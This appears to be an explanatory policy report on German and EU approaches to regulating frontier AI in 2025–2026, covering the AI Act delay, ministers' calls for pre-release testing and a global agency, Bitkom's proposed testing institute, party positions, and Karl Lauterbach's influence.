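On 18 November 2025, the German and French governments called for postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by twelve months. The next day, the Commission presented the digital omnibus, which proposed a delay of up to 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit checks, and up to a year for AI inside products such as machines and medical devices.

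Companies had a practical argument for the delay, because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were not ready. But a better standard that arrives a year later does not help a person whom a flawed hiring system has already rejected. According to Superintelligence, a week before the negotiations in Strasbourg on 28 April, civil society groups objected that the package gutted protections, while industry thought it did not go far enough.

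The EU postponed important rules. Further parts of the Act took effect without them at the beginning of August 2026, according to *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* in the Berlin newspaper taz (Bergt, 2026). The government therefore got much of what it wanted on timing. Makers of diagnostic software, a field Lauterbach wants to expand, also gain time. Frontier labs gain much less because their main duties already applied.

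Meanwhile Germany was completing its own law to implement the AI Act. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed it on the day of the vote because companies would finally know which authority was responsible for what (*Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, 2026). A document from the Hamburger Senat (2026) lists the law as the first item on the 10 July agenda of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states.

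### What does the government want from frontier labs?

Wadephul gave the clearest answer at the United Nations on 26 September, when he criticised AI companies' reliance on voluntary commitments. ntv reported that he demanded better testing before release and the reporting of security flaws, and described him as a minister in favour of worldwide requirements.

This answers two of the four questions that make a proposal specific. AI companies would be bound, and they would have to test their models and report flaws. It is unclear who would check the results and what would happen to a company that ignored these requirements. "Security flaws" could mean weaknesses in a model that let users get around its safeguards, or weaknesses that the model finds in other people's software. In the second case, the company would have to warn the software's maker before attackers found the same weakness.

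US President Donald Trump had rejected stricter regulation before Wadephul spoke, ntv reported. Without US participation, an agreement would not bind most of the leading labs in their home country.

Wildberger's proposal for a global agency, modelled on nuclear oversight, is harder to reconcile with what he said in May. Nuclear inspectors act before anything reaches the market, so an AI agency built on that model would supervise the development phase, including training runs and unreleased models held by labs. Wildberger may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may want such supervision only for a few especially dangerous models. He does specify a type of supervisor, which Wadephul and Lauterbach don't do in their calls.

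On 27 October the government said that the safety of powerful AI needed more research and that it supported common safety standards, according to the Bundestag's news service. It was also expanding its own ability to assess advanced models. It is unclear whether by "standards" the government meant binding rules or technical recommendations, or whether it wants the power to stop a model's release.

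Bitkom had put forward a plan for such assessments in June. *AI Security Institute* (2026) proposes a new German institute that would test current and forthcoming frontier models under controlled conditions and give the government reproducible results to base its decisions on. Bitkom wanted at least 100 million euros for the first two years and at least 75 million a year after that, roughly the level of the British AI Security Institute. It wanted the money released only if the institute managed to recruit top people.

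The running cost would be about 0.014 per cent of the 2026 federal budget. Testing frontier models is far cheaper than building one, so Germany could afford serious oversight even if the European model Lauterbach wants proved too expensive.

Getting access to models would be harder for a German institute than getting money. The British institute tests unreleased models because companies agree to let it. Unless it worked for the Commission, a German institute would depend on the same goodwill, a dependence Wadephul criticised. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models and to demand access for them. That would give German testers legal backing without a new treaty, though mainly for models on the European market.

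The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, addresses similar issues. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States or China. It is unclear whether Germany signed. Wadephul would see the declaration as at best a first step, because it relies on the kind of promise he had criticised in September.

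### What did the other parties demand?

The Bundestag debated AI on 25 September, the day before Wadephul's speech. The Greens had requested the session, an *Aktuelle Stunde* (a short debate on a topical subject), and speakers from several parties thanked them for it, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reported that members of various parties called for more AI safety and greater independence.

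Lauterbach's two concerns were therefore common in the Bundestag two months before he complained to *Der Spiegel* about Germany's dependence on American providers. It is unclear whether he spoke that day or how far the parties disagreed. Their motions and written questions show their priorities more clearly.

The Greens come closest to Lauterbach's combination of demands. In late October they called on the government to strengthen state oversight and press for binding safety requirements for powerful, increasingly autonomous AI, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). Konstantin von Notz went further in September, when he demanded a moratorium on new AI applications.

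The Greens also want Europe to build up its own AI industry. Their Bundestag motion *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* describes how the American government placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls in June 2026, which cut off foreign users. The Greens called this a wake-up call. The episode is also the best evidence for Lauterbach's later warning that reliance on American models makes German industry easier to blackmail, since it shows that the American government can cut off access and has been willing to.

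**The AfD** has pursued both subjects separately. In June it introduced a motion for a national push to the top of the digital world, according to Hausding's *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten* (2026), published before the debate. In October it asked the government about the risks of large language models after reports that Anthropic's Mythos could quickly find weaknesses in existing code, according to the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). The question doesn't show that the AfD wants stricter rules, because asking the government a question doesn't commit a party to a position.

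### Where do Lauterbach, the SPD and the government differ?

| Subject | Lauterbach | SPD | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear | Supported the German implementing law; its view of the duties for frontier models is unclear | Wants looser rules for industrial AI; supported a delay of the high-risk duties |
| International agreements | Wants international regulation, with no known details | Unclear | Wildberger wants a global agency; Wadephul wants more than voluntary commitments |
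| Oversight of frontier labs | Warns of uncontrolled AI; no known specific demand | Unclear | Wadephul wants testing before release and reporting of security flaws; the government is expanding its capacity to assess models |

The government column combines statements by individual ministers with agreed policy. A minister's speech doesn't bind the cabinet, and Wildberger's agency may not be a German negotiating position. The SPD column contains little, partly because a governing party tends to settle its disagreements inside the coalition.

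Lauterbach, a Social Democrat, and the two Christian Democratic ministers agree that Germany can't deal with the risks of frontier models alone and that Europe should develop more AI of its own. Lauterbach explicitly supported Wildberger's plan for more data centres.

Lauterbach disagrees with the government most clearly about money, because he thinks it invests far too little for a competitive European model. They could also disagree about regulation if he wanted an international body to approve training runs, since Wildberger argued in May against restricting development. But such a body could also delay the European model Lauterbach hopes for, so he might well side with Wildberger.

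### Did his calls change anything?

There is no evidence that Lauterbach's calls changed government policy, and the timing makes a large effect unlikely. Wildberger asked for strict tests before market launch in May and for a global agency in early September, before the mid-September reports of Lauterbach's call. The government had also been dealing with the subject since at least July 2025, when it answered an AfD question about AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways (Bundesregierung, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen*, 2025).

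Wadephul's speech came about ten days after Lauterbach's call, but the foreign minister had reason enough to mention AI at the UN without prompting from a member of the Bundestag. Many other people were raising the alarm that month. Anthropic's chief executive had called for better control and slower development across the industry, and other company heads had agreed. Nine researchers responded to the chief executive's call on 14 September, in comments collected in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). They supported regulation and evaluation and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

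Lauterbach may have had more effect on public attention. He is one of Germany's best-known politicians, and Deutschlandfunk illustrated its report on the growing calls for regulation with his picture. As chair of the research committee, he may also have helped bring about its October session on the safety of AI agents, although any parliamentary group can propose a subject.

In early December, his criticism of AI funding was only two weeks old, too recent to judge fairly. On regulation, he could try to get the SPD and the CDU/CSU to introduce a joint motion asking the government to negotiate for mandatory testing before release. The CDU/CSU would find it awkward to refuse, because its own foreign minister has already called for better testing at the United Nations.
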